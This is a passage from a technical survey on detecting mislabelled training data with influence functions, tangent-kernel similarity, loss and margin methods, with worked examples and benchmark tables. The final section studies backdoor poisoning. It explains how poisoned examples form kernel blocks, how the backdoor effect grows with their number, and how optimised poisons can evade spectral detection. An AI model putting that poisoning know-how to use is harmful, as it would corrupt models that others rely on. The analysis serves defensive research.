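The product p · p′ is the probability that a class drawn from one prediction matches a class drawn from the other. A larger exponent t shrinks weak similarities relative to strong ones, so thousands of loosely related images don't outweigh a few close ones. The conflict between two examples is k if their labels differ and −k if they are the same.

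In the three-image example, with k = 0.8 for each pair, the ship's conflicts add up to 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Each frog has a conflict of 0.8 with the ship and −0.8 with the other frog, which add up to 0. The sum thus blames the frogs for part of a conflict that the ship caused, and a correct example near several wrong ones could get a high total. To correct this, Kim and colleagues divide the data into a suspected group and the rest. They look for the division with the most conflict between the two groups, minus a penalty λ for each suspected example. Finding the best division exactly is computationally intractable for large datasets, so they approximate it:

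1. Add up each example's conflicts with all the others.
2. Put every example with a total above λ in the suspected group.
3. Recalculate the totals, reversing the sign of every conflict with a suspected example.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the group stops changing.

With λ = 0.5, the ship joins the suspected group in the first round. The frogs' totals then fall from 0 to −1.6, while the ship's stays at 1.6.

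The graph can also distinguish wrong labels from images that don't belong in the dataset at all. Both tend to have a high loss, but a mislabelled frog image conflicts strongly with other frog images, whereas an image unlike any other has conflicts close to zero. The calculation takes little compute because it needs no gradients. For the 1.2 million ImageNet training images and a large network, computing the features took 6,900 seconds and the graph algorithm took another 420, compared with 21,000 seconds for computing every example's gradient.

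In a 50-epoch training run on ImageNet with some wrong labels, the method became less accurate overall at detecting them after epoch 30. Kim and colleagues suspect that the network had begun to memorise the errors.

### Self-influence

Training on correctly labelled frog images also pushes the network towards predicting "frog" on similar images. This helps it fit the other correct frog labels but makes it harder to fit a frog image mislabelled "ship". The network can learn that wrong label only from the mislabelled image, so removing the image from the training set should sharply raise the loss on it.

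Koh and Liang estimate this rise with an influence function. Apart from a factor of one over the number of training examples, the estimate for an example z is

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where H is again the Hessian. For the three images, the exact answer is easy to calculate. Kernel regression on all three has a squared error of 0.41 on the ship and 0.13 on each frog. Leaving out the ship raises the error on it to 3.24, a rise of 2.83. Leaving out a frog raises the error on it by only 0.87.

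Garima and colleagues use TracIn for the same purpose. For a network with one output, each checkpoint contributes e²K(x, x) times the step size to an example's score, where e is the prediction error. The formula contains no comparison with other examples. They affect the score only indirectly, because the error stays large for longer when they don't support the label.

The signal therefore fades once the network has memorised the wrong label. The choice of checkpoints also matters because networks learn some classes sooner than others. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the highest-scoring examples at the 30th checkpoint included more mislabelled deer and frogs, while those at the 150th included more trucks.

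High self-influence shows that an example lacks support from the rest of the data, which can happen even when its label is correct. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, ranked the original MNIST training set of handwritten digits, without adding any errors. They judged 16 of the top 20 images to be "wrongly labeled or ambiguous", including some 3s that look more like 8s. The ranking is useful to someone who will look at the images, but deleting the top-ranked images automatically would also remove difficult, correctly labelled digits.

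Duplicates cause the opposite failure. Garima and colleagues note that deleting one of several near-copies may have no effect, even if the copies together have a large influence. If a dataset contains two copies of a frog image, both labelled "ship", each copy reinforces the other's label, which lowers the self-influence of both.

### Harm to a trusted set

If a trusted set is available, the defender can ask whether an example makes the model worse on clean data. The score adds up the example's influence on the loss of every trusted example v:

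harm(z) = −Σ_v ∇ℓ(v)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

A positive score means that giving z more weight would raise the loss on the trusted set. For example, suppose the trusted set contains a frog image with a similarity of 0.8 to each of the three training images. Kernel regression on all three predicts 0.29 for it, but the correct value is 1. Removing the ship raises the prediction to 0.8, while removing one of the frogs lowers it to 0.

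Correctly labelled examples can also be harmful. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, after deliberately removing from the training data most of the children who had not been readmitted. Four children remained, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. For one such error, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who had been readmitted pushed the model towards the error, and the fourth pushed against it. All four labels were correct, but the model made these errors because the four children no longer represented children in general.

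The method also depends on what the trusted set contains. If no trusted image resembles a frog, the mislabelled frog's gradient will probably have little in common with the trusted examples' gradients, and the score will be close to zero. Trusted examples that the model already predicts almost perfectly also contribute little, because their loss gradients are small.

### Why networks learn isolated errors late

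Many detectors flag examples with a high loss early in training, without using any explicit similarity. The neural tangent kernel helps explain why this works.

An eigenvector of the Gram matrix is a pattern of values across the training examples that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the amount of rescaling. Any set of labels is a sum of such patterns. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that in a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer, gradient descent learns each pattern at a rate set by its eigenvalue. After k steps with step size η, the total squared error on the training set is approximately

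Σ_i (1 − ηλ_i)^(2k) (v_i · y)²

where v_i is an eigenvector of length 1 and λ_i is its eigenvalue. Patterns with large eigenvalues disappear from the error first.

For the three images, the Gram matrix without the ridge has an eigenvalue of 2.6 for the pattern in which all three values are equal and 0.2 for patterns whose values add up to zero. The labels (1, 1, −1) are the sum of a shared part, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and a part that separates the third label from the other two, (⅔, ⅔, −1⅓). With a step size of 0.3, each step multiplies the remaining error in the shared part by 0.22 and in the other part by 0.94. After three steps, the outputs are about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.10. The model still classifies the mislabelled image as a frog, and its error there is about twice as large as on the other images. After 50 steps, every output is within about 0.06 of its label, so all the losses are close to zero.

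Real data has the same structure to some extent. Using two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR-10, Arora and colleagues found that the true labels consisted mostly of patterns with large eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all patterns. In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) found that the matrix of tangent features for 10,000 aeroplane and automobile images had only 10 to 20 singular values larger than a tenth of the largest. The squares of these values are the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, so a few patterns dominate early learning.

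Li and colleagues also proved that, for data in tight clusters, a wide network with one hidden layer predicts the true label of every training example if training stops early enough. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels randomised, the losses of an early-stopped network clearly separated most clean images from most corrupted ones. With 50% randomised, the losses of the two groups overlapped more.

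Early stopping is closely related to the ridge in kernel regression, since both limit how far the model can follow patterns with small eigenvalues. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, used this connection to train networks without stopping early. One of their methods gives each training example an adjustable number b_i and fits its label with f(x_i) + λb_i, where λ is a constant. This number can absorb a label that the network would otherwise have to memorise. They proved that in very wide networks the result is the same as kernel regression with a ridge of λ². b_i therefore ends up equal to λ(K⁻¹y)_i, which is λ times the numerator of the leave-one-out formula. Hu and colleagues discard these numbers after training, but the numbers could also be used to list suspect labels.

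On CIFAR-10 with 60% of the labels wrong, their method reached a test accuracy of 83.9%, compared with 78.7% for early stopping with the same loss function. The experiment used ResNet-34, which probably changes too much during training for their theory to apply. The eigenvalue argument is therefore a good explanation for very wide networks and a plausible one for ordinary networks. It also implies that networks learn rare but correct examples slowly, so using early loss to find wrong labels produces some of the same false alarms as using self-influence.

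### Errors that similar examples share

So far we have considered one wrong label among correct ones, but people often repeat a labelling error on similar examples. The table shows each signal when all three images are frogs but one, two or three of them are labelled "ship". Each cell lists the three images' scores in order. The last row uses the trusted frog, and a negative value in that row means leaving out the image improves the prediction.

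| Signal | Frog, frog, ship | Frog, ship, ship | Ship, ship, ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out error | 1.0, 1.0, −1.8 | 1.8, −1.0, −1.0 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 |
| Conflict in the relation graph | −1.6, −1.6, 1.6 | 1.6, −1.6, −1.6 | −1.6, −1.6, −1.6 |
| Rise in own squared error if left out | 0.87, 0.87, 2.83 | 2.83, 0.87, 0.87 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 |
| Error after three training steps | 0.56, 0.56, −1.10 | 1.10, −0.56, −0.56 | −0.01, −0.01, −0.01 |
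| Change in error on the trusted frog if left out | 0.29, 0.29, −0.51 | 0.51, −0.29, −0.29 | −0.06, −0.06, −0.06 |

With two wrong labels, the first four signals all flag the only correct one. With three wrong labels, they flag nothing. The wrong labels now form the pattern with the largest eigenvalue, so gradient descent learns them almost immediately and early stopping doesn't help.

Better similarity scores would not solve this problem, because nothing in the training set shows whether a group of trucks labelled "automobile" is an unusual type of automobile. The theoretical guarantees assume that such cases do not occur. For two classes labelled −1 and +1, Li and colleagues allow at most a quarter of the labels in any cluster to be wrong. Hu and colleagues require each class's correct label to be more common than any particular wrong one, and note that the class cannot be identified otherwise.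 *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels* (2016) likewise proves that nearest-neighbour classification resists random errors except on examples whose labels are "totally misled".

The trusted frog provides the missing information, and the last row of the table identifies the wrong labels in all three cases. But the signal is weak when all three images are mislabelled. Leaving out one image reduces the error on the trusted frog only from 1.86 to 1.80, because the other two still push the prediction towards "ship". Leaving out all three reduces it to 1.0, so a defender who suspects a systematic error may need to test groups of similar examples.

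## How well do similarity scores find mislabelled examples?

A similarity score is worth computing only if it finds more wrong labels than methods that need less computation. The methods that need the least computation use only the class scores that a network produces during ordinary training, with no gradients or Gram matrix, and they work well enough to be hard to beat.

### Loss, margin and confident learning

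Cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the example's label. It ignores how the network divides the remaining probability among the other classes. The logit margin takes this into account. It is the highest logit of any other class minus the logit of the labelled class, where logits are the class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. The margin equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities.

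Suppose a network gives an image labelled "ship" a probability of 0.40 for "ship" and 0.55 for "frog". It gives an image labelled "cat" a probability of 0.30 for "cat" and 0.10 for each of seven other classes. The loss is higher for the cat (1.20) than for the ship (0.92), so it ranks the cat as more suspicious. The margin is higher for the ship (0.32) than for the cat (−1.10), so it ranks the ship as more suspicious. The margin is probably the better guide here, because the network gives "cat" a low probability but gives no other class a higher one.

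Neither measure works at the end of training if the network has memorised the wrong label. Area under the margin, an established method, therefore averages the margin over all epochs. Pickler and colleagues propose a variant that averages the probabilities over all epochs and then computes the margin from the averages.

It matters whether the averaging comes before or after the margin is calculated, because margins have no limit, whereas probabilities stay between 0 and 1. Suppose a wrong label has a probability of 0.1 in the first half of training and 0.9999 in the second half, after the network has memorised it. A correct label on a difficult image might have a probability of 0.6 and then 0.9. In both cases, one rival class has the remaining probability. The wrong label's margin is 2.2 and then −9.2, which averages −3.5, while the correct label's margin averages −1.3. A higher margin is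 more suspicious, so area under the margin would rank the correct label as more suspicious than the wrong one. Averaging the probabilities first gives the right order, with margins of −0.2 for the wrong label and −1.1 for the correct one.

Confident learning instead estimates how many examples of each class are mislabelled as each of the other classes, then uses these estimates to decide how many examples to flag.

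1. Split the training set into parts and train a separate network for each part, leaving that part out. Every example then has a prediction from a network that never saw its label.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples with that label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Assign each example to a class whose threshold its predicted probability exceeds, choosing the most probable class if there are several.
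4. Count how often each assigned class occurs with each given label, and estimate the number of wrong labels from the cases in which they differ.
5. In each class, flag that many examples, starting with those whose own label has the lowest probability.

The thresholds compensate for classes where the network is generally less confident. The last step has several versions, and the one given here is called "prune by class".

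### What the cheap methods achieve

Pickler and colleagues compared 25 detectors of these kinds. They tested them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar image dataset with 100 classes), and two image datasets with real labelling errors, Clothing1M and Food-101N. They also used the human labels that Wei, Zhu and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10, and seven tabular datasets with 20% symmetric noise. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels that each method missed when it flagged exactly as many examples as there were errors. Flagging examples at random would miss 80% of the errors if 20% of the labels were wrong, and 91% if 9% were.

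| Dataset and share of wrong labels | Final loss | Confident learning | Area under the margin | Margin of averaged probabilities | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 20% | 9.0 | 9.3 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric, 50% | 8.5 | 9.3 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10, pairflip, 20% | 13.3 | 33.1 | 8.3 | 6.1 | 80 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric, 20% | 12.6 | 13.7 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 80 |
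| CIFAR-100, pairflip, 20% | 49.3 | 63.1 | 22.2 | 17.7 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10, human majority vote, 9% | 33.9 | 37.4 | 23.9 | 23.4 | 91 |
| CIFAR-10, human, hard version, 40% | 15.8 | 16.5 | 13.1 | 12.6 | 60 |
| Clothing1M, 38% | 32.3 | 38.4 | 29.1 | 28.4 | 62 |
| Food-101N, 19% | 43.8 | 44.7 | 37.7 | 35.1 | 81 |

The margin of averaged probabilities was the best of the 25 methods on both sets of human CIFAR-10 labels and on Clothing1M, and close to the best on the other image datasets. Pickler and colleagues recommend it as the default when nothing is known about the errors. It did less well on some of the tabular data. On fetal heart-rate recordings, it missed 30.6% of the wrong labels, compared with 20.9% for a method that clusters examples by their training history.

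The loss at the end of training is a much weaker baseline than the table's first rows suggest. It did reasonably well against symmetric noise but missed almost half of the pairflip errors on CIFAR-100. With pairflip noise, the network's predictions are split between two particular classes, which the margin measures directly. Memorisation can also make the final loss unreliable. On a tabular dataset of human activities, it missed 33.9% of the errors, while the loss averaged over training missed 5.5%. A study that compares a new score only with the final loss may therefore have chosen a baseline that is easy to beat.

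Human errors were harder to find than random ones. On the majority-vote labels, the best method missed 23.4% of the errors. In a set of 50,000 images with 4,500 wrong labels, it would miss about 1,050 of the errors and flag about as many correctly labelled images for a person to check. Clothing1M also has an extreme case of similar examples sharing errors. One of its 14 classes has 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most detectors did no better than chance on it.

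Cross-validation, which is meant to protect confident learning from memorisation, had mixed effects. On the majority-vote labels, confident learning missed 37.4% of the errors with cross-validation and 76.5% without it. But with pairflip noise on CIFAR-10, cross-validation raised the share of missed errors from 21.1% to 33.1%. When Pickler and colleagues added cross-validation to area under the margin, the method did worse on every image dataset, and it missed 18.7% of the pairflip errors on CIFAR-10 instead of 8.3%. They suggest that networks trained on less data make worse predictions, and that scores from separate networks may not be comparable. Confident learning also normally determines how many examples to flag, so fixing that number could put it at a disadvantage. But when both methods flagged the number that confident learning had produced on the majority-vote labels, it missed 37.9%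 of the errors and the margin of averaged probabilities missed 30.6%.

None of these scores requires clean data, although Pickler and colleagues used clean labels to choose initial training settings for the images with synthetic noise. In a separate experiment, they used correct labels for up to 10% of the training set to choose which epochs to average. On the majority-vote labels, this reduced the share of missed errors only from 23.3% to 22.3%. Unless a trusted set already exists, a method that requires one should improve on the margin by more than one percentage point to justify the labelling work.

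The benchmark covers only detectors that work from a network's class scores. It leaves out influence functions, kernels, and neighbour-voting methods that rely on a separately trained feature extractor. The evidence about similarity scores comes from other studies, which use different networks and measures.

### Self-influence compared with plain loss

In a network with one output, TracIn's self-influence depends only on an example's prediction error and the length of its tangent features. With the usual classification loss, ranking examples by the size of the error alone gives the same order as ranking them by loss. The kernel changes that order only if some examples have much longer tangent features than others. An experiment therefore needs a loss baseline to show whether the kernel contributed anything.

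In 2017, Koh and Liang flipped the labels on 10% of 4,147 emails and trained a logistic regression model to recognise spam from the words in each email. They then simulated a person checking the emails one by one and correcting any wrong labels. Checking in order of self-influence, which used no clean data, found the flipped labels sooner than checking in order of training loss or at random. This result held across 40 repetitions with different flipped labels.

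The advantage of self-influence over loss may come from emails full of rare words. Few other emails constrain the weights of those words, so a linear model can fit such an email almost individually, and its loss is low even if its label is wrong. Its self-influence can still be high, because the inverse Hessian gives more weight to directions that the other emails leave unconstrained. Regularised logistic regression also satisfies the assumptions behind influence functions, but neural networks do not, so the result may not carry over to them.

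Garima and colleagues tested a neural network on CIFAR-10 after mislabelling 10% of the training images. They gave each of these images the wrong label to which a network trained on clean data assigned the highest probability, which produces more plausible mistakes than random flipping. For a given number of images checked, TracIn's self-influence found more of these errors than influence functions or representer points, which attribute predictions to training examples through the last layer. The comparison doesn't show whether any of the three methods finds errors better than the loss averaged over the checkpoints TracIn uses.

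In a more recent experiment, Zhu and Cangelosi changed 10% of the training labels at random and counted how many of the errors appeared among the examples with the highest self-influence, using cutoffs from the top 10% to the top 50%. They argue that self-influence has a better theoretical basis than the size of the loss, because it reflects how the rest of the data supports an example. They did not compare the two scores experimentally, so it also remains open here whether self-influence finds more errors than the loss does.

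In an experiment by Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, self-influence was barely better than random checking at finding mislabelled images. They assigned 20% of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images to random classes and trained a ResNet-18 on the full set for 100 epochs. Finding 80% of the errors would have required checking 75% of the images in order of their influence-function scores, compared with about 80% in random order.

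Ko and colleagues explain that self-influence depends on the length of an example's loss gradient, which can be shorter for a mislabelled example than for a clean one. This is probably because the network memorises the wrong labels, since a network with 11 million parameters can easily fit 2,000 labels in 100 epochs. If so, the loss at the end of training would also be a poor guide to which examples are mislabelled. The experiment does not include that loss or a margin for comparison.

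The researchers' own method found over 80% of the errors in the first 300 images. If the random classes could include the original one, only about 360 of the 400 reassigned images were mislabelled, so finding over 80% of them means that at least 288 of the first 300 images had wrong labels. The method takes the trained network, moves its parameters a few steps in the direction that raises the loss on the chosen examples, and records how much each example's loss changes. Ko and colleagues suggest that the loss on a clean image changes less because other images support its label. Like loss covariance, the method measures losses after the parameters have moved, so it can still distinguish between examples whose gradients are all close to zero. The result is promising, but it comes from a small dataset with random errors.

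### Influence on a clean validation set

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, tested influence methods on CIFAR-10 with noisy human labels. They trained a ResNet-34 on these labels and scored each training example by its estimated effect on the loss over a clean validation set. Influence functions and TracIn became ineffective once the network had fitted the noisy labels.

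Ye and colleagues attribute this to the sharpness of the validation loss. A minimum is sharp if small changes to the parameters raise the loss steeply. An influence function predicts the change in loss from the slope at a single point, which is a poor approximation in a sharp region. They prove, under certain assumptions, an upper bound on how often an estimator gets the direction of an example's influence wrong. The bound is lower when the highest validation loss near the parameters is lower.

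Their remedy has two stages. They first tune the trained network on the clean validation set for 1,000 steps, using a procedure that lowers the highest loss within a small distance of the current parameters. They then give each training example z the score

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H_v⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

where H_v is the Hessian of the validation loss after tuning, which they approximate by a diagonal matrix. High scores indicate wrong labels. The table gives the results as percentages. Average precision is a way of calculating the area under the precision-recall curve.

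| Method | AUROC, majority vote | Average precision, majority vote | AUROC, hard version | Average precision, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 50 | 9 | 50 | 40 |
| TracIn | 53.9 | 28.9 | 65.7 | 62.9 |
| Influence functions, end of training | 59.7 | 33.5 | 65.8 | 68.4 |
| Influence functions, best checkpoint | 63.7 | 49.6 | 79.0 | 81.3 |
| GEX | 87.4 | 78.0 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| New score, ordinary tuning | 95.2 | 76.3 | 95.9 | 94.3 |
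| New score, tuning to a flat minimum | 96.1 | 79.5 | 96.5 | 95.0 |

GEX, an earlier method, used 32 copies of the network tuned on the validation set in this experiment. On the human labels for CIFAR-100, GEX had an average precision of 89.1%, against 85.4% for the new score, but with a single copy GEX fell to 84.3%. The poor results for TracIn don't contradict those of Garima and colleagues, who measured each example's influence on itself rather than on a validation set.

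The improvement is large, but little of it comes from flatness. Ordinary tuning on the validation set already gives an AUROC of 95.2%, and seeking a flat minimum adds about one percentage point. The influence formula matters far more than flatness. When Ye and colleagues applied the standard influence function to the tuned network on the hard version, the AUROC was 41.5%, which is worse than guessing. Tuning had made the gradients on the validation set very small, and the standard formula multiplies by them.

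Apart from the choice of Hessian, the new score is the self-influence formula, evaluated in a network that has just been tuned on clean labels. Such a network would probably also have a high loss on many of the mislabelled examples. The natural baseline is therefore the tuned network's loss or margin, but the main comparison includes only other influence methods. Most of the benefit may come from training on clean data rather than from the gradients.

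These results are hard to compare with those of Pickler and colleagues because the networks and measures differ. On the majority-vote labels, the margin of averaged probabilities had a precision and recall of 76.6% with no clean data, while the new influence score had an average precision of 79.5% with a clean validation set. Detectors of similar quality could easily produce those two figures, so they are not evidence that influence now works better than the margin.

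### Would more accurate influence estimates help?

The failures may occur because the inverse Hessian is hard to approximate. The influence functions in the table use LiSSA, an iterative approximation. Ye and colleagues also tried EK-FAC, which Zhu and Cangelosi argue is considerably more accurate for large networks. On the majority-vote labels, EK-FAC's AUROC was 57.0% at the end of training, slightly below LiSSA's, and 70.0% at the best checkpoint. Choosing an earlier checkpoint therefore helped more than using a better approximation.

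Influence estimates are still only moderately accurate. Zhu and Cangelosi retrained networks on random halves of four image datasets and compared the actual outputs with those that influence functions predicted. The rank correlation was between 0.43 and 0.50, but this does not measure how well the estimates find wrong labels. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, describe the detection of mislabelled examples as a "proxy task" for data attribution, which means explaining a model's behaviour by its training data. They propose measuring an example's effect directly, by training the finished model a little further with and without the example and comparing the results. This can also expose wrong labels, but the experiment took about 400 hours of graphics-processor time for one dataset of film-review sentences.

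Influence functions estimate the effect of removing one training example, but even the exact effect may not be what someone cleaning a dataset needs. In *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) used 22 datasets to study models that add up the predictions of many small decision trees. Retraining without each example in turn reliably identified the single most influential example for a prediction, as it must by definition, but it was poor at identifying the most influential set of examples. Estimates that needed less computation did better. Cleaning a dataset usually means correcting hundreds or thousands of labels together, so the effect of removing examples one at a time may be misleading, especially if similar examples share an error.

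### Errors in one direction

Most of the experiments with synthetic noise spread the label errors over all classes. In *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) instead studied label errors that affect one group. They kept only the 4s and 9s from MNIST, about 5,900 of each, and relabelled a random 20% of the 9s as 4s. They then trained a small convolutional network on these labels and calculated each training image's average contribution to the network's errors on the test images it misclassified.

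At one threshold, this method flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.40% of the correct ones. The paper's conclusion gives these figures as over 90% and under 1%. About 1,190 of the 11,800 labels were wrong, so the first pair of figures implies that about 96% of the flagged images were mislabelled, and someone checking them would waste little time.

The same approach did much worse on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, after changing 20% of the positive labels to negative. Mislabelled images still tended to have higher scores, but many correctly labelled images also had high scores. For one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful training images had a wrong label. Some of the others had odd patterns or artefacts, which suggests that the score was picking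 out unusual images as well as mislabelled ones.

One possible reason is that Jørgensen and colleagues calculated the Hessian for only the last layer, because the whole network was too large. The task is also harder, and the network may not have learned it well enough to detect a wrong label. The MNIST result probably overstates how well the method works. Jørgensen and colleagues tried several architectures and chose the one in which flipped labels did the clearest damage, which favours a score based on damage to test predictions. The method also needs test images with reliable labels. Neither experiment includes a loss or margin baseline.

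Real labelling bias could be harder to detect than either experiment suggests. Labels within the class of 9s were flipped at random, so four out of five similar images still had the correct label. Annotators who systematically misread one style of 9 would give similar images the same wrong label, so those labels would look consistent.

### Tests of direct similarity

The influence studies rank examples by their effect on a loss and don't check whether similar examples have conflicting labels. Kim and colleagues' relation graph compares examples directly and needs no trusted set. They report that it found label errors better than the other methods they tried, on ImageNet photographs, recordings of environmental sounds and sentences from film reviews. This is the best evidence that relations between examples add useful information. But the graph's similarity combines last-layer features with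 predicted probabilities, so the result doesn't test the rest of the tangent kernel. Pickler and colleagues' benchmark doesn't include the graph.

None of these studies compares the strongest baselines with a score that uses the empirical NTK between different examples. TracIn's self-influence comes closest, but it uses only the kernel value of each example with itself. The leave-one-out error from kernel regression would use the whole Gram matrix, and researchers could compute it for the same network that supplies the margins. It might have an advantage after the network has memorised its training labels, because tangent features don't shrink with the prediction error as loss gradients do. But the kernel would also reflect any wrong labels that the network had memorised.

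## What trace does a backdoor leave among similar examples?

Examples with the same trigger and the same label reinforce one another, which appears as a block of high values in a Gram matrix. The more examples the block contains, the better the attack works and the less mislabelled the examples look.

### Blocks and eigenvalues

When the rows and columns of the Gram matrix are sorted so that the m poisoned examples come first, the similarities among those examples fill the top left m by m block. If each poisoned example has a similarity of 1 to itself, s to every other poisoned example and 0 to every clean one, the block has 1s on the diagonal and s everywhere else. Each of its rows then sums to 1 + (m − 1)s. Multiplying the matrix by a vector that has the same nonzero value on every poisoned example and zero elsewhere therefore scales the vector by 1 + (m − 1)s, which is its eigenvalue.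 Vectors that are zero on the clean examples and whose entries on the poisoned examples sum to zero have an eigenvalue of only 1 − s. With 500 poisoned examples and s = 0.8, the two eigenvalues are 400.2 and 0.2.

Ordinary classes also form blocks. Seleznova, Weitzner and colleagues (2023), in *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse*, describe how the empirical NTK changes during training until two examples of the same class have higher values than two examples of different classes. In their simplified model, patterns that distinguish whole classes have the eigenvalue

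(a − b) + m(b − d)

where a is an example's kernel value with itself, b is the value for two examples of the same class, d is the value for examples of different classes, and m is now the number of examples per class. For 5,000 images per class, with a = 1, b = 0.3 and d = 0, this gives about 1,501. The largest eigenvalues of a full training set will therefore usually belong to ordinary classes, even if the poisoned examples are far more similar to one another.

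The trace is easier to find within the target class. Suppose the images labelled "bird" include 5,000 clean ones and 500 poisoned ones. Any two clean images have a similarity of 0.3, any two poisoned images 0.8, and any mixed pair 0.1. The largest eigenvalues of this part of the Gram matrix are about 1,523 and 378, and all the others are below 1. The eigenvector for the second has almost all its weight on the poisoned images. If all three similarities were 0.3, the second eigenvalue would shrink to 0.7 and the eigenvalues would no longer distinguish the poisoned images from the rest of the class. Spectral signatures, an established kind of detector, look for a dominant direction like this within each class. But 500 near-duplicate photographs of one real bird could produce the same eigenvalue.

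Whether the poisoned images form a block depends on how the network learned its features. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) compares the hidden features of networks trained on poisoned data in two ways. After ordinary training with labels, the poisoned images formed a separate cluster, both for BadNets and for Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. After self-supervised training, which ignores the labels, they lay close to images of their true class. Training without labels is less likely to give the patch much weight.

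Other evidence suggests that poisoned examples don't form a tight block. *COLLIDER* (2022), a training method meant to resist backdoors, relies on the observation that the gradients of poisoned examples are scattered and tend to be longer than those of clean examples. But loss gradients depend on prediction errors as well as shared features, so this pattern may reflect how well the network fits the poisoned examples more than how similar they are.

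### How the effect grows with the number of poisoned examples

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, calculates the effect of a block of poisoned examples on kernel ridge regression. The calculation assumes that the m poisoned examples are nearly identical and that clean examples have a negligible effect on the output at the trigger. It uses these symbols:

- y is the target label, as a number.
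- k is the kernel value of a poisoned example with itself, and therefore roughly its value with any other poisoned example.
- k₀ is the kernel value between a triggered test input and a poisoned example.
- c is the ridge, equal to the number of training examples n times a constant λ.

Since the poisoned examples are interchangeable, they all get the same weight α in the regression. The weights must satisfy (Gram matrix + ridge) × weights = labels, and every poisoned row of this equation reads kmα + cα = y. Each weight is therefore y/(c + km). The output at the triggered input is the sum of m such weights, each multiplied by k₀, so the poison shifts it by

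Δf = k₀ · y · m / (c + km)

For example, let n = 50,000 and λ = 0.001, so c = 50, and let y = 1, k = 1 and k₀ = 0.9. Five poisoned examples shift the output by 0.08, 50 shift it by 0.45, 500 by 0.82 and 5,000 by 0.89. The shift is nearly proportional to m while km is much smaller than c, then levels off at k₀y/k, which is 0.9 here. If λ stays fixed as the training set grows, c grows too and the shift depends on the poison rate m/n, but if c stays fixed, the shift depends only on the number of poisoned examples.

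The assumption about clean examples conceals something important, because they help the model to isolate the trigger. Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, give the exact effect of adding one poisoned example p to kernel regression without a ridge. The output on a triggered input a changes by

[φ⊥(p) · φ⊥(a)] / [φ⊥(p) · φ⊥(p)] × (y − f(p))

where f(p) is the clean model's output on the poisoned example and φ⊥ is the part of a feature vector that no combination of clean examples can reproduce. Take the invented features for frog, truck and patch, with the stamped truck (0, 2, 3) as the poisoned example and the stamped frog (2, 0, 3) as the test input. Clean images account for the first two features, so only the patch remains, and the fraction is 9/9 = 1. If the attacker stamps the training image more faintly, with a patch strength of 1, the fraction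 becomes 3/1 = 3. The model then has to put more weight on the patch to fit the label, so the full-strength patch has a larger effect at test time.

Hayase and Oh used this kernel model to design poisoned images for a network that distinguishes trucks from deer. The optimised images generally had weaker triggers than ordinary poisoned images, but ten of them gave an attack success rate of 72.1%, against 21.3% for ten ordinary ones. The kernel came from a network trained on clean data. With a kernel from random starting weights, the success rate fell to 11.3%. If each example has a similarity of 1 with itself, the largest eigenvalue of a kernel block of ten examples is at most 10, so an effective attack can leave very little trace in the spectrum.

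Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, study a ridge regression with one feature for the ordinary content and one for the trigger. If the training data contains only poisoned examples, the two features always occur together, and the model can explain the label by the content alone. Clean examples with the same content but a different label rule this out. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the model shows the attacker's behaviour on inputs with the trigger but different content to the degree

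L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

The constants a and c measure how strongly the ridge penalty limits the model's reliance on the content and the trigger, respectively. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. As the number of clean examples grows without limit, L approaches n_p/(n_p + c), which is Granziol's formula with both kernel values and the label set to 1.

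Clarke and colleagues saw the same effect in a small network that classified handwritten digits. They stamped a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, labelled them "7", and trained the network further on these images and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network then classified only 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7". Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%, whereas adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2%. BadNets experiments on CIFAR-10 normally include thousands of clean images that resemble the poisoned ones, so Granziol's approximation is reasonable there. But because the poisoned examples' effect depends on the rest of the dataset, an auditor who trained on a suspicious group alone might wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

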